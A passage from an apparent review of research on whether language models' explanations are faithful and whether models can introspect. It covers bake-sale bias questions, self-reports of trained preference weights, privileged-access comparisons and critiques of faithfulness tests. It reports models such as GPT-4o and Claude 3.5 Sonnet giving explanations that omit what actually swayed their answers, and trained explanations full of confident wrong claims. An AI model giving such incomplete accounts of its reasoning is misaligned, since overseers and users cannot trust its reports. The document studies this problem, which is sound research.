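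One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the model is asked which of them is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined and explained that the behaviour was ambiguous. Its explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which had almost no effect on its answers (0.03 on the study's scale), and never mentioned their wealth, which had a large effect (0.64). When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often named the man who had asked for help, although his behaviour was as ambiguous as before.

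The model therefore refused to judge partly because wealth was mentioned. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught it to be careful when social groups come up. That caution is probably good, and "undetermined" was the correct answer, but the explanation left out what had triggered that answer.

One medical question asked about the long-term treatment of a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused food. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers more than any other concept in the question (an effect of 0.32), but the model's explanations never mentioned it, for no obvious reason. They always cited her vital signs, which had a much smaller effect (0.07).

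On 30 questions about social groups, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. GPT-3.5, the older model, scored highest both times, but with so few questions the margins of error overlap widely. The average score also doesn't show which kinds of influence the explanations left out. GPT-3.5's explanations more often left out a social bias, while GPT-4o's more often left out the effect of caution, and most people would consider the first worse.

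### Reporting weights learned in training

These omissions might mean that a model has no usable information about what sways it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found that GPT-4o does have some when a researcher asks for it. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. A character picks the option with the higher weighted total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Macbeth is choosing a flat and his weights are 60 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area. A flat that scores 0.9 on height and 0.5 on area gets

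60 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.5 = 34

and one that scores 0.4 and 0.1 gets 20, so he takes the first.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, but never showed them the weights. They then used new choices by the models to estimate the weights the models had learned, and asked the models in separate conversations to state those weights. The models couldn't see their own choices in these conversations, and common sense didn't help, since a character was as likely to want a small flat as a large one.

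The stated weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without this training, the correlations for the same models were 0.10 and −0.01. When the researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75. The best published result for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

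The extra training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not set, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model choosing cereal for a new character relies on common sense, and an outsider with the same common sense could guess the weights. The training may have partly taught the models how to use the scale.

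Plunkett and colleagues asked about each attribute by name, which is much easier to answer than "explain your answer". GPT-4o therefore reported random preferences moderately well but never mentioned the wealth of the men at the bake sale. Cheah and colleagues found the same gap in models that could detect a cue's effect but didn't mention it.

They don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose as Macbeth would may also have taught it to describe Macbeth's preferences, much as someone can know that they like high ceilings without observing how they decide.

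### Knowledge that an outsider lacks

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses "privileged access hypothesis" for the idea that a model can draw on internal information about itself that its behaviour doesn't reveal. To test it, researchers compare the model with an equally well-informed outsider. Some apparent self-knowledge fails this test. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that could identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, after writing a sentence. Another model could identify that temperature equally well by reading the sentence.

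The evidence from stricter comparisons is mixed. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it predicted that behaviour better than a second model trained on records of it. But Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model can predict its answer by silently working it out, which doesn't require knowing *why* it gives that answer.

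Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, came closer to testing why a model gave its answer. They had an automated investigator look for odd behaviour in models' replies to realistic requests and edit the requests to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 tries. The function took two inputs named "max" and "min" but didn't treat them as a maximum and a minimum. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error once in 30 tries.

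Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the results of such edits. Each model learned to predict both itself and the other from the same data. The other model did as well as the model itself, so there was no sign of privileged access. This doesn't directly conflict with the results of Mayne and colleagues, who used many larger models and their ordinary explanations, whereas these were small models answering yes or no after special training. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write full explanations. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

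*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports evidence on the other side. Training a model on a fixed set of labels to predict its own behaviour also changed that behaviour. Its predictions fitted the new behaviour better than the behaviour the labels described. An outsider who had learned only from the labels would have had no reason to adjust their predictions in this way.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that even privileged access would fall short of introspection. Everything a model does depends on its internal states, so it is not enough for a report to depend on them. To introspect, in their sense, a model must also represent those states *as* its own. They retested four models on detecting when researchers had altered the models' internal activity. The models often reported an alteration when only the wording of the prompt was unusual, which suggests that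 they were detecting something odd rather than the alteration itself.

### Whether the tests suit the explanations

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that existing tests can establish faithfulness. Most of these tests edit the input and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. Researchers developed this approach for other kinds of explanation, such as highlighting the words that influenced a classifier, and it relies on assumptions that often don't hold for language models.

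It assumes that a model treats the same input the same way each time, but a language model can give different answers and explanations on repeated tries. It also assumes that similar inputs lead to similar reasoning, but removing a comma can change a model's answer. Finally, it assumes that each part of the input contributes separately, so that deleting a part reveals its importance. But a model may instead answer from what it learned in training, and some models still report a sentiment after researchers have deleted every word that expresses one. Unnatural edits can also make a model refuse or behave oddly.

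These are good reasons to distrust a single edit, but careful researchers can allow for most of them. Mayne and colleagues avoided deletions and unnatural text by using existing records. They tried three wordings of the prompt on one model and found no significant difference. They also estimated the effect of chance by asking two models the same questions repeatedly. Chance accounted for about a third of the shortfall from a perfect score in Qwen 3 32B and a seventh in Gemma 3 27B. Herrewijnen and colleagues set simulatability aside in a footnote, describing it as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, so they don't examine this kind of test in detail.

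They also assert that models have no access to the processes that produce their answers. The reports of random weights make such a general claim hard to defend, whatever mechanism produced those reports.

They propose judging explanations by *actionability* as well, meaning whether the explanations help people make better decisions. A model could translate a technical analysis into plain language for non-experts. It could give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Several models could argue different sides of a question for a group of people to weigh. Researchers would then compare the decisions people make with and without the explanations, including how often people accept a wrong answer because the explanation is persuasive.

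Whether someone can safely act on an unfaithful explanation depends on what the explanation is for, though Herrewijnen and colleagues say nobody can. A doctor can check whether normal blood pressure lowers the risk of heart disease without knowing whether blood pressure influenced the model's answer. A company that wants to know whether a model favours women for nursing jobs can't learn this from the model's good argument for hiring a woman, and would do better to swap the candidates' sexes and ask again.
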